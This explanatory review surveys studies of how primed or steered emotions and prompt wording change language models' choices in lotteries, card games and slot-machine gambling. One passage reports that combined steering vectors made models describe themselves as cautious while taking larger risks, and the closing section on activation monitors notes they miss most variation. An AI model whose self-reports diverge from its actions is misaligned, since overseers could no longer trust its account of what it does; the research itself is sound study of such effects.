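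The researchers induced each emotion in two ways. For priming, they prompted the model to pretend to be a person feeling the emotion, which the prompt described in statements about, for example, not being safe or expecting the worst. For steering, they added an emotion vector to two of the model's layers while it wrote its reasoning and answer. They built the vectors from GoEmotions, a collection of short online comments labelled by emotion.

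### A formula for accepting a gamble

Each lottery question offered either a sure amount S or a chance p of winning G. Tak and colleagues describe the choice with a version of prospect theory:

advantage of gambling = w(p) × G^ρ − S^ρ

The exponent ρ sets how quickly extra money loses value. For example, a chooser might face a choice between $5 for certain and a 10% chance of $100, and take the odds at face value, so w(p) = p. At ρ = 1, the gamble is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 5, so the chooser gambles. At ρ = 0.5, each amount counts as its square root, so the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the certain $5 is worth about 2.24. The chooser then refuses the gamble.

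The function w(p) converts a stated probability into the weight it carries in the decision. Tak and colleagues use a form named after the economist Drazen Prelec:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. Raising β makes the chooser more pessimistic. With β = 2 and α = 1, w(p) = p², so a 70% chance of winning counts as 49% and a 10% chance counts as 1%. Lowering α gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a 1% chance counts as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%.

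A logistic rule then turns the advantage into a probability of gambling:

P(gamble) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(τ × advantage + b)])

Here τ measures how closely choices follow the advantage, and b is a tendency to gamble or to avoid gambling, regardless of the payoffs. A chooser with a very high τ and a b of zero almost always takes the option it values more, while one with a τ near zero gambles about equally often whatever the prize.

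Each test lottery was a choice between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble with a similar average payoff, 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. The gamble's chance of winning was between 30% and 70%.

### Fear and anger in the lotteries

Without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected value when it reasoned first. It switched sharply from refusing the gamble to taking it at about the point where taking it became worth more on average than refusing. When models answered without reasoning, their choices often barely changed with the gamble's value.

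Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar divide among 20 models. The choices of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an expected-value maximiser, while the correlations for leading conversational models were below 0.5. Comparisons within families of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning causes the divide, although the study used only three basic pairs of gambles.

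Fear moved Qwen3-4B away from this baseline, and priming moved it much further than steering did.

| Measure | No induced emotion | Primed fear | Steered fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles accepted | Nearly all that beat the sure amount on average | Almost none | Fewer, but still more when the gamble is worth more |
| Value of money (ρ) | About 1 | Lower, and unstable across wordings | From about 0.95 down to 0.8 as steering gets stronger |
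| Weight on probabilities | Nearly accurate | Even high probabilities count for little | Small and moderate probabilities count for too little |
| Loss aversion (lambda) | About 1 | Not measurable, because the model refused every gamble | Up to about 1.5 |

Primed anger instead made the model accept more gambles, including ones worth less than the sure amount. Steered anger produced a smaller shift, and the model's choices still followed expected value. Fear and anger shifted choices in the same directions that Lerner and Keltner reported in people, but the priming effects were larger, since frightened people still take many gambles. Even priming with "mild" fear could stop nearly all gambling.

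Steering was easier to adjust. At ρ = 0.95, the model accepts an even chance of a prize only if it is worth about 4% more on average than the sure amount, and at ρ = 0.8 only if it is worth about 19% more. At high enough steering strengths, though, the model also became worse at identifying the better gamble.

The table seems to show that fear changes both how the model values money and how it weighs the odds, but these may be the same change. When the chooser is indifferent between the two options, the formula gives

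S ÷ G = w(p)^(1/ρ) = exp[−(β/ρ)(−ln p)^α]

The switching point depends only on the ratio β/ρ here, so halving ρ moves it as far as doubling β. The switching points show that a model steered toward fear requires better terms, but not whether it gives less weight to large prizes or rates its chance of winning them lower. Asking the steered model to state its chance of winning would help distinguish these explanations.

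Tak and colleagues also don't report a random-direction control. This is a serious gap, because in Lin and colleagues' games, random vectors moved small models' choices as far as emotion vectors did. Similarly, in *The Pain Axis* (2026), a fear vector produced harmful choices in 3% to 16% of trials, and random vectors of the same size produced them in 8% to 19%. Steered fear and steered anger did move lottery choices in opposite directions, which favours a real emotional effect. But if a random vector is equally likely to encourage or discourage gambling, two random vectors would match the human pattern for fear and anger one time in four.

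### Losses, unknown odds and consistency

Tak and colleagues measured loss aversion by offering the model coin flips with a possible gain and a possible loss, each between $5 and $14. Steering towards fear raised lambda, the weight given to losses relative to gains, from about 1 to about 1.5, which is below the human average. The steered model also accepted a possible loss, however small, only if the gain included a fixed extra amount. They cite an experiment in which frightening cues raised people's loss aversion too.

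Another test measured ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. The model could draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from an urn with 50 balls in an unstated mix. A red ball won the same prize either way. Qwen3-4B strongly preferred the known urn. Sadness weakens this preference in people, and steered sadness weakened it in the model, especially at high stakes. Primed sadness slightly strengthened the preference. The effect of steering may not generalize, since the results for the larger Qwen3-8B were erratic.

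Tak and colleagues also tested four axioms of rational choice:

- completeness, which requires the model to compare any two options and give the same answer when they swap places
- transitivity, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A
- continuity, which they tested by gradually raising the chance of a good outcome and checking that the model switched from the sure option to the lottery only once
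- independence, which requires a preference between two lotteries to survive when both are mixed with the same third lottery.

Models that reasoned first satisfied these axioms more often. Priming and steering both modestly reduced Qwen3-4B's consistency, and stronger doses reduced it more. In the tests of continuity and independence, the model was instructed to maximise its money, so a lower score there may partly mean that the emotion made it pursue that goal less.

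Even without an induced emotion, Qwen3-4B was inconsistent when it priced ordinary goods such as mugs and umbrellas. On average, it would sell an item for $5.17 but pay $7.89 to buy one. A trader could buy an item from the model and sell it back at a profit of $2.72. People usually make the opposite error and ask too much for what they own. Steering the model towards sadness raised its average buying price to $9.95 and left its selling price almost unchanged at $5.21.

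### Reasoning about fear and reasoning fearfully

The models' written reasoning differs sharply between priming and steering. When Qwen3-8B chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow under primed fear, it first wrote that the user wanted it "to pretend to be a human experiencing fear". It then discussed what a frightened person would prefer and chose the $100. Under steered fear, the reasoning contained lines such as "I'm shaking. Wait, no, that's not right." Tak and colleagues call the first pattern "thinking about emotion" and the second "emotional thinking".

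Primed models seem mostly to follow an implied instruction. Qwen3-4B was asked whether it was morally better to save one life for certain or to take a gamble that would save either three lives or five. When primed with fear, it correctly calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but still chose to save one, saying that the prompt had told it to pretend to be afraid. Fear of a bad outcome can't justify this choice, because even the gamble's worst outcome saves more lives. Qwen3-8B, when primed with anger, said it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because an angry person wouldn't care. When it was steered towards anger instead, it took the $30.

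Priming can have the same all-or-nothing effect when no emotion is involved. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of a larger or smaller prize. The model normally switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Telling the model it was "barely risky" changed nothing, while "slightly risky" made it gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens. Strengthening two internal features related to risk instead moved the switching point to between 65 and 75 tokens. The contrast that Tak and colleagues found between extreme priming and graded steering is therefore probably a general difference between instructions and vectors, and is weak evidence about emotion.

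Emotional text also seems to matter less when the prompt doesn't also give the model a role to play. According to *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), putting a fixed emotional sentence before a question usually changes accuracy only slightly. Those tests used benchmarks, so they are only indirect evidence about choices between gambles.

Priming could still give a model an affect-like state as well as an instruction. Sun and colleagues found that upsetting sentences shift a model's activations towards unpleasantness, and a fear prompt may do the same. To separate the two influences, researchers could keep the fear prompt and steer the model away from fear. If the model still refused every gamble, the instruction alone would be enough to explain the refusals.

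Steering gives better evidence of an affect-like influence, since the prompt doesn't mention an emotion. However, the steered model's reasoning about the $100 also became confused. It kept returning to which option was "worse", although the task was to choose one, and it broke off mid-sentence before giving an answer. Some of the apparent fear may therefore be a loss of competence. That example used a steering strength of 100, the top of the range that worked best for Qwen3-8B, so weaker steering may cause less confusion.

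Steering seems to do more than make a cautious answer word more likely. Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only while it reasoned, stopping before it answered, and its choices shifted in broadly the same way as when they steered it throughout. But its fearful reasoning was still in the context when it answered, so the model may simply have picked the answer that fitted that text. An experimenter could check this by giving the same reasoning to a model that was never steered.

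### Why reasoning increases the effect of emotion

Reasoning brings models closer to expected value, yet it also makes induced emotion more powerful. Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose that fear makes every gamble seem $2 worse, and that a gamble is worth $1 more than the sure amount. In the logistic rule, with τ = 5 for a model that reasons and b = 0, the probability of gambling falls from 99% to 1%. With τ = 0.1 for a model that barely responds to payoffs, it falls only from 52% to 48%. The same fear changes choices more in the model that responds more strongly to payoffs. These numbers are invented, but the test lotteries were all close calls, so a small penalty could flip many choices.

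Reasoning also lets a primed model work out what a frightened person would do. For steered models, some of the increase may be unrelated to emotion, since reasoning also strengthened the effect of random vectors in most of the models Lin and colleagues tested.

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models largely ignored the order of the options and whether the problem described gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. Calculation protects against these changes because it can give the same answer however the problem is presented. It gives less protection against an emotional role, which gives the model a goal other than money, or against a steering vector that disrupts the calculation itself.

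Reasoning also seems to help more when a model is trained to do it than when a prompt asks for it. When Fan and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason step by step, its switching point rose from about 125 tokens to about 140, further from the risk-neutral value of 100. In the study by Ge and colleagues, asking for a mathematical explanation often made choices less rational than asking for a single sentence.

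### Changing risk preference without inducing an emotion

Researchers can also shift a model's risk-taking with a vector that they derive from its choices. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) did this with Gemma-2-9B in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*. The model chose between two gambles that could pay $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities, and a new random gamble then replaced the one it rejected. They repeated this 3,000 times without showing the model its earlier choices.

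This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of sampling in which each step depends only on the one before. If π(A) is how strongly the model favours gamble A, the method assumes that

P(choose A over B) = π(A) ÷ [π(A) + π(B)]

A gamble that the model favours twice as strongly as its rival should therefore win two times in three. Over many rounds, each kind of gamble appears among the winners in proportion to the model's preference for it, so the record of winners shows what the model prefers and how strongly.

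Zhu and colleagues then asked the model for one word describing how much each gamble appealed to it, and recorded its activations. They used Lasso regression, which keeps only the most useful predictors, to predict a gamble's place on the preference map from these activations. The coefficients formed the steering vector.

Adding this vector made Gemma choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector made by contrasting words such as "danger" and "threat" with words such as "safety" and "protection" had little effect on choices. The smaller Gemma-2-2B always took the risky option in these tests, and none of the vectors changed that.

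The choice-based vector also affected how the model described everyday risks. Under positive steering, for instance, it called stealing a cable connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts.

These results show that a researcher can change a model's risk-taking without inducing fear or anger, but the vector may still be related to affect. The gambles differed in expected value as well as in risk, and Zhu and colleagues recorded the activations while the model judged each gamble's appeal, so the vector may represent how attractive a gamble is. A general sense that an option is good is close to what Slovic and colleagues mean by affect. The vector may therefore be closer to integral affect than the fear vectors are, because it comes from the model's response to the gambles themselves.

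Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested choice-based vectors more strictly, comparing them with eight random vectors in each of four models. The models decided how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon. Going further could earn more but risked a loss. Vectors derived from the models' own choices changed their decisions in all 16 tests, and the typical effect was about 42 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' effects. Vectors derived from descriptions of risk-taking people, such as thrill-seekers, changed decisions in none of 40 tests but changed answers to personality and risk questionnaires in 31 of 40.

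Emotion vectors also come from text about people's feelings, so they might change what a model says more than what it chooses. Tak and colleagues found that steering was "largely cosmetic" for many tasks when models didn't reason first. Kocielnik and colleagues measured immediate answers, so description-based vectors might have had more effect if the models had reasoned first.

The choice-based vectors had strong effects, but a vector from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. This suggests that it captured how to play that game more than a general willingness to take risks. By combining vectors, Kocielnik and colleagues also made reported and actual risk-taking move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. An agent could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking larger risks.

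Some internal patterns that track a financial situation have no clear effect on choices. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separates paper losses and gains from realized ones, a difference that affects later risk-taking in people. Steering the model either way along this direction did not change its median wager. Finding a fear-like pattern while a model reads about a loss would likewise not show that the pattern affects its next bet.

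### Whether the shifts improved any decision

None of the lottery shifts improved the expected value of Qwen3-4B's choices, because those choices were already close to the best possible. Half of the lotteries were worth 5% to 15% more than the sure amount, and half were worth less by the same margins. A model that refused every gamble out of primed fear would therefore score the same on this test as one that recklessly accepted every gamble. Each would be right half the time and give up about 5% of the sure amount per question on average.

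The difference between priming and steering is clearer in expected earnings. Of the 100 combinations of gain and loss, 45 are profitable on average, and an agent that accepted each of these once would expect to earn $82.50. With a lambda of 1.5 and no demand for a fixed extra amount, it would accept only 19 of them and expect to earn $55. Under primed fear, it would accept none and earn nothing. Steered fear reduces expected earnings less because the agent rejects the least profitable gambles first.

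The gambles Zhu and colleagues used to test their vector show why changing an agent's general risk attitude is an imprecise way to improve its decisions.

| Gamble | Average result | Sure alternative | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | +$3,200 | +$3,000 | Gamble |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$5 | Equal |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | −$3,200 | −$3,000 | Sure loss |
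| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$5 | Equal |

Steering the model towards risk improves its result by $200 on the gamble with the large gain and worsens it by $200 on the one with the large loss. Steering it towards caution does the reverse. The model would do better on both only if it became better at judging which gambles are worth taking.

Steering can improve a model's choices if the model starts with a known bias. Llama-3.3-70B normally chose a sure 50 tokens over an even chance of 110, although the gamble is worth 55 on average. Steering it slightly towards risk would correct that. Strengthening the features that Fan and colleagues used shifted the model too far, and it then accepted an even chance of about 75 tokens, worth 37.5 on average. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on the model's own lottery choices and steered along its direction.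 This let them set the prize at which the model switched to the gamble anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

Steered sadness is the best candidate for raising payoffs because it weakened Qwen3-4B's preference for known odds. If the unknown urn paid $33 and the known one $30, and red and black were equally likely to be the majority color in the unknown urn, the unknown urn would be worth $1.50 more on average. An agent with a weaker preference for known odds would be more likely to choose it. But both urns in the test paid the same, so the change in Qwen3-4B's choices did not raise its average payoff. Avoiding the unknown urn is also sensible if whoever filled it wants the agent to lose.

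Fear steering may bring an agent's choices closer to those of a loss-averse user. A user with a typical human lambda of about 2 would refuse a coin flip that wins $14 or loses $10. Neutral Qwen3-4B would accept it, while the model steered to a lambda of 1.5 would refuse. But fear steering also made the model less consistent and, at high strengths, worse at telling good gambles from bad ones. A developer could get the same caution more safely by training the model to a chosen level of risk aversion, as Buchanan and Foster did.

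## Learning from wins and losses in card and slot-machine tasks

The lotteries stated their odds, so the models had nothing to learn from winning or losing. An agent at work usually has to learn the odds from its own results. Emotion could then also affect how soon the agent settles on one option and what it does after a loss. Card and slot-machine games can measure settling too early and chasing losses, which are both forms of impulsivity.

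### Playing the card game without an induced emotion

Large language models are good at the Iowa Gambling Task when no emotion is involved. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it to five models and 120 people in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They replaced the decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs, which made it harder for a model to rely on training data about the original game. In each of the 80 rounds, the models received a list of all their earlier choices and results.

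All five models beat the human average, by 1.1 (GPT-4o) to 2.5 (DeepSeek-R1) standard deviations. In the last ten rounds, people chose from the two good decks 62% of the time and GPT-4o did so 71% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so more than 95% of the time.

To compare how people and models learned, Li and colleagues fitted a formula in which each result changes the value of the deck it came from:

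new value = A × old value + worth of the latest result

A win of x is worth x^α, and a loss of x is worth −λ × x^α, where λ is the weight of losses relative to wins. The average α was 0.32 in people and between 0.82 and 0.95 in the models. The parameter A is the share of a deck's old value that survives each round. It averaged 0.71 in people and between 0.86 and 0.99 in the models.

The difference in α matters most for rare, large losses. On deck B in the original game, nine cards in ten win $100 and the tenth has a net loss of $1,150. With the average human parameter values, the nine wins together count for almost four times as much as the loss, so the deck looks attractive. With Claude's parameter values, the loss counts for about 28% more than the nine wins together, so the deck looks bad.

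The values of A imply that a result from ten rounds ago keeps about 3% of its weight for a typical person and 80% for DeepSeek-R1. The formula Li and colleagues use therefore implies that models weigh recent and past results more evenly than people do, although their paper concludes the opposite. Models also have the whole history in the prompt. Better memory and better arithmetic could explain much of their lead, without anything like a somatic marker.

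The models also settled on one good deck more firmly than people did. Claude made 88% of its last choices from deck D and 9% from deck C, while o4-mini made 15% from D and 80% from C. People split theirs about evenly. Li and colleagues attribute the models' preferences to how often each deck carries a penalty. But Claude and o4-mini preferred different decks, so each may have stayed with whichever good deck it found first. That habit doesn't reduce winnings here, because C and D pay the same on average, but an agent that settled on deck B would lose money.

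### How mood affects the card game in people

de Vries, Holland and Witteman (2008), in *In the winning mood*, ran three small studies of mood and the card game, with 137 Dutch students in total. They scored each block of 20 cards as the number of good cards minus the number of bad ones, and predicted that mood would matter only in the second block. By then players have met the first big penalties but usually can't yet explain which decks are bad. De Vries and colleagues expected happy people to trust their gut feelings at this stage and sad people to deliberate.

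In the first study, students who reported a better mood scored higher in the second block (correlation 0.35). In the other two, students watched either a funny clip from *The Muppet Show* or a sad one from *Schindler's List*. In the second study, the happy group scored 6.2 in the second block and the sad group scored 1.4. In the third, which used a computerised version of the task, the scores were 3.6 and −1.7. Each gap amounts to two or three cards out of 20.

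When de Vries and colleagues pooled the studies, mood had no reliable effect on the other blocks, but in the computerised version the sad group did much better in the last block (12.9 against 5.8). The film studies had no neutral group, so they can't show whether happiness helped or sadness hurt. De Vries and colleagues conclude that no mood is right for decisions in general.

### Imagined scenes and the learning curve

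Ho and colleagues adapted this design for language models. They asked a model to describe, in about 100 words, an imagined scene that would make it happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion. In one anger scene, an employer sarcastically dismisses a hard-working friend while the rest of the team watches in silence. They then placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and started the card game.

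Human readers identified the intended emotion in 95% of 80 scenes. Six small open models also rated the scenes for pleasantness and arousal. Ho and colleagues dropped Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-mini, whose ratings for anger and sadness overlapped, and continued with GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. These checks show that the scenes were emotional, but not that they put the models into an affect-like state, because Ho and colleagues asked the models what emotion the text expressed and did not measure their activations.

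Each model played as three kinds of agent:

- a Query agent, which saw a list of its past choices and results
- a ReAct agent, which wrote a short piece of reasoning before each choice
- a Reflexion agent, which also kept a brief note on strategy and updated it as the game went on.

Every combination of model and agent played with 18 random seeds, both with and without an emotional scene. Ho and colleagues shuffled the decks because the models favoured certain letters. The table shows average second-block scores, first without an emotional scene and then after an anger scene.

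| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 7.8 → 8.8 | 4.1 → 6.1 | 12.2 → 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 → −3.1 | 3.6 → 1.9 | 7.2 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −2.7 → −8.6 | 0.0 → 0.4 | 1.8 → 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.7 → −5.2 | −0.6 → −3.8 | 3.6 → 2.0 |

None of these 12 differences is statistically significant. Ho and colleagues compared anger with no emotion 48 times, across the first block, the second block, both blocks together and the final profit. Two of the comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce between two and three. Both came from Qwen3-4B as a ReAct agent, whose profit fell from 18% of its starting money with no emotion to roughly zero with anger. Ho and colleagues conclude that emotion has no stable average effect on how well the agents play.

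That is a fair summary of the separate tests, but they could have missed a moderate effect. Ho and colleagues calculated the smallest difference each test would detect 80% of the time. For the Reflexion agents, which learned best, it was between 6.1 and 8.0 points. Mood had effects of 4.7 and 5.3 points in the two human film studies, so the tests could easily have missed effects of that size in these agents.

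The tests of the Query and ReAct agents were more sensitive, but several of these agents hardly learned. In five of the 12 combinations, the agent chose at least as many bad cards as good ones in the second block even without an emotional scene. Qwen2.5-7B as a ReAct agent scored zero in both blocks of every neutral run and made no profit, as it would by drawing ten cards from each deck. Its test looks the most sensitive, at 1.2 points, only because the agent did the same thing each time.

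Anger lowered the average profit in ten of the 12 combinations, including all nine that didn't involve GPT-oss-20b. On average, profit fell by about 6% of the starting money. If anger had no effect, a split this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, although the combinations weren't fully independent because they shared models and payoff schedules. Analyzing all the games together would have been a better test of a small average effect than running 48 separate analyses.

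Ho and colleagues also contrast their result with the human study, but the comparison is loose because De Vries and colleagues compared happy people with sad people, whereas the detailed tests on models compare anger with no emotion. For the other emotions, Ho and colleagues mainly show learning curves for GPT-oss-20b as a Reflexion agent. There is therefore little evidence on whether a happy scene would help a model more than a sad one.

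### Anger after a bad start

After finding no general effect, Ho and colleagues looked for conditions under which anger mattered by comparing each Reflexion agent's scores in the first and second blocks. When GPT-oss-20b had chosen mostly bad cards in the first block, it usually corrected itself in the second, but less so after an anger scene. Qwen3-4B showed a weak, non-significant version of this pattern, and the other two models did not show it clearly.

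Ho and colleagues suggest, based on the models' written reasoning, that GPT-oss-20b forms firm rules from its early results and then follows them, so anger could make it stick to a bad rule. Llama-3.1-8B kept adjusting to its most recent results, so it had less of a rule to stick to.

They describe the effect as anger making agents "less sensitive to penalties", which is more specific than the evidence allows. To look at how GPT-oss-20b chose, they fitted a formula in which

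chance of choosing a deck ∝ exp(β × average result so far + γ × uncertainty)

A higher β means that past results guide the choice more, and a higher γ means that the agent is more drawn to decks it has seldom tried. After an anger scene, β was lower around rounds 21 to 30. The average result combines wins and penalties, so a lower β means that both guide the choice less. The estimate of γ was higher between rounds 20 and 40, which would mean that the agent was more drawn to seldom-tried decks. That fits poorly with the idea that anger makes the agent stick to its first choices.

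Anger also changed how early some agents committed to a deck. Ho and colleagues defined commitment as the start of the first run of three identical choices. As a Query agent, Qwen2.5-7B committed about 11 rounds earlier after an anger scene (1.29 standard deviations), while GPT-oss-20b committed 0.85 standard deviations later. Anger also reduced the number of decks that both Qwen models tried in the first ten rounds as Query agents, and increased it somewhat in GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B.

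The Qwen2.5-7B result is unlikely to be a fluke of testing many combinations, because its p-value of 0.0003 would stay below 0.05 even after a strict correction for about 70 tests. The opposite result in GPT-oss-20b is less certain. With 18 runs in each condition, an effect of that size corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.015, which would not stay below 0.05 after correcting for the 12 combinations of model and agent.

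Three identical choices in a row are also weak evidence of commitment. An agent picking decks at random would start its first such run at about round 19 on average, and an agent may abandon the deck right after the run. Early commitment counts as impulsive here only if it also leads to worse results. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second-block score fell from −2.7 to −8.6 and the profit from +3.5% to −9.7% of the starting money, but neither change was significant. Across all the agents, earlier commitment did not consistently go with worse choices.

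One scene of about 100 words may be too little to influence 100 rounds of play. It stays in the conversation, so the model can still refer to it in round 90, but by then the prompt may also contain dozens of results that show which decks are good. In people, too, a film clip of two and a half minutes affected mainly cards 21 to 40. Reading an anger vector at every choice would show whether the state fades or persists but is outweighed by the payoffs. Ho and colleagues propose a different extension, in which emotional memories are added, removed or weakened after particular wins and losses.

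That extension would also come closer to Damasio's theory. The affect from a scene about a friend's dismissal is incidental and applies equally to all four decks, so it can't mark deck B as dangerous. Glover tied emotion vectors to particular options, but only in a simplified choice between two paths.

### Anxiety and exploration in an older model

The idea that an emotional scene could change how a model explores goes back to *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023). The study used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that newer models have since replaced. The model first wrote about something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a neutral fact. It then chose between two slot machines for ten rounds, each with its own average payoff that the model had to discover.

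Coda-Forno and colleagues separated three influences on each choice:

chance of choosing machine 1 = Φ(w₁V + w₂V/TU + w₃RU)

V is the estimated difference in payoff between the machines, TU is the total uncertainty about both, and RU is how much more uncertainty there is about machine 1 than machine 2. Φ converts the sum into a probability. A high w₁ means that the model tends to choose the machine with the higher estimated payoff, and a high w₃ means that it tends to choose the less familiar one. A high w₂ means that its choices follow the estimated payoffs less closely when total uncertainty is higher, which the researchers call random exploration.

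Happy prompts led to more exploitation, less exploration of both kinds and higher rewards than anxious prompts did. The comparison between anxious and neutral prompts is unreliable because the article calls the difference non-significant but gives a p-value of 0.003. The term "random exploration" is also awkward because the researchers set the model to give the same answer to the same prompt every time, so its choices varied only with the payoffs and prompts.

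Settling early was the right policy in the slot-machine game because further exploration mostly wasted rounds. The average payoffs of the two machines usually differed by much more than the noise in a single result, so one try at each would identify the better machine at least 90% of the time. In the card game, deck B looks good at first, so a player who commits after a few cards may be misled. An emotion that makes an agent commit earlier would therefore raise its earnings on the slot machines and could lower them in the card game.

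Later work has not shown that the 2023 result holds generally. The title of a later version of the article, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, no longer mentions exploration. Ho and colleagues found that anger reduced exploration in some agents and increased it in others, but their detailed tests did not cover anxiety.

### Chasing losses with no emotion induced

Models can also gamble badly without any attempt to make them emotional. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each and a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the bet. Each dollar bet returns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 on average, so the best policy by expected value is to stop immediately. Two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, are open, and the other four are Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.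 All are small or fairly old.

A second game offered three investments: a 10% chance of 9 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times, or a 50% chance of 1.8 times. In the versions given to the two open models, all three also returned an average of 90 cents per dollar staked, so a preference among them reflects a preference about variance rather than average payoff. The open models also played a wheel game with the same average return but without stated odds.

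Lee and colleagues measured three habits:

- aggressive betting, the average bet as a share of the current balance
- loss chasing, the average relative rise in that share after a loss, with falls counted as zero
- extreme betting, the proportion of bets that stake at least half the balance.

The second index needs careful interpretation because a bet's share of the balance rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same. A player who bets $10 from $100, loses, and bets $10 again goes from betting 10% of the balance to 11.1%, a rise of 11%. With $30 bets, the share goes from 30% to 42.9%, a rise of 43%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the index as a measure of exposure after a loss, not of larger bets.

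When the game fixed every bet at $10, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5% for Gemma to 72% for Llama. After one loss, the share of their balance that the models bet rose by 58% on average with variable bets and by 10% with fixed ones. Some of the 58% must come from the loss itself, which shrinks the balance, and the variable bets were larger and so shrank it more. But the share also rose by 28% after a win, when repeating the same bet would have lowered it, so the models sometimes raised their bets.

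Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely, so Lee and colleagues also compared fixed and variable bets with the same maximum. Models in one group always had to bet the maximum, while those in the other could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher with variable bets at every maximum from $10 to $70. An experiment with Llama then added one freedom at a time.

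| Betting rule | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds | Average bet | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game sets every bet at $70 | 18% | 1.0 | $67.80 | 2% |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 45% | 1.9 | $36.60 | 5% |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 100% | 15.9 | $30.90 | 85% |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 100% | 15.1 | $31.10 | 80% |

Being able to choose again raised the expected loss. The model that could revise its bet staked less each time but played about 16 rounds. Each dollar staked loses an average of 10 cents, so its expected loss was about $49 per game, compared with about $7 under the fixed $70 rule.

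Lee and colleagues attribute the bankruptcies to loss chasing, because players who can change their bets can choose how much to stake after a loss. The table equally fits the simpler description that the model keeps playing. The rules also made continuing easier for some players than for others. After losing a fixed $70 bet, a player had $30 left and could continue only by staking all of it, while a player with free bets could try again with a few dollars. Continuing to play a losing game is still impulsive, whether or not the stakes go up.

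### Prompts, goals and missing calculations

Much of this behaviour depends on the prompt. Lee and colleagues added as many as five statements to it, such as an instruction to maximise rewards or a hint that a hidden pattern may exist. Among four models that could choose their bets, bankruptcies rose from 11.5% of games with none of these statements to 59% with all five. In a separate test with a $70 maximum, the two GPT models went bankrupt in 40% and 56% of games with all five statements, and in none under a plainer prompt.

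One instruction told the models to set their own target. In the investment game, this raised the share of games ending in bankruptcy from about 19% to 36%, although the effect was small in Llama and negligible in Gemma. By a strict count, some models also raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of games with this instruction and almost never without it.

A target gives a model a non-emotional reason to take risks. Claude-3.5-Haiku, down to $66, wrote that it wanted to reach at least $100 and needed to gain $34 or more, which it could not do if it stopped. In a game that loses money on average, a few large bets are more likely to reach a distant target than many small ones, so extreme bets can make sense for a model with such a target, even though pursuing the target is unwise.

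Other losses seem to come from models not calculating the expected value, or not acting on it. Lee and colleagues told models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately was best. With free bets, this cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% in Gemini, from 15% to zero in Gemma, and from 82% to 47% in Llama. Llama's remaining bankruptcies look most like those of a person who knows the odds and keeps playing, but a small model may also just fail to follow instructions.

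### Whether the internal signals are affect-like

Lee and colleagues looked for signs of the three habits in the activations of Llama and Gemma. They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After removing the effects of the balance and the round number, they predicted each index from 200 of these features. The table gives the share of the remaining variation that the features predicted in games not used for fitting, first for Gemma and then for Llama. A value below zero means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

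| Game | Aggressive betting | Loss chasing | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| Investments | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.31 |
| Wheel | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.15 | −0.02 / 0.03 |

Most of these values are clearly above chance, but they are low. A monitor that read the features during the slot-machine game would fail to predict about 90% of the variation in loss chasing. It would still add some information to the game log. For aggressive betting by Gemma, the log alone predicted 14% of the variation, the features alone 17%, and both together 20%. The monitor would have to be fitted to each game separately, because features that predicted risk in one game failed to predict it in another.

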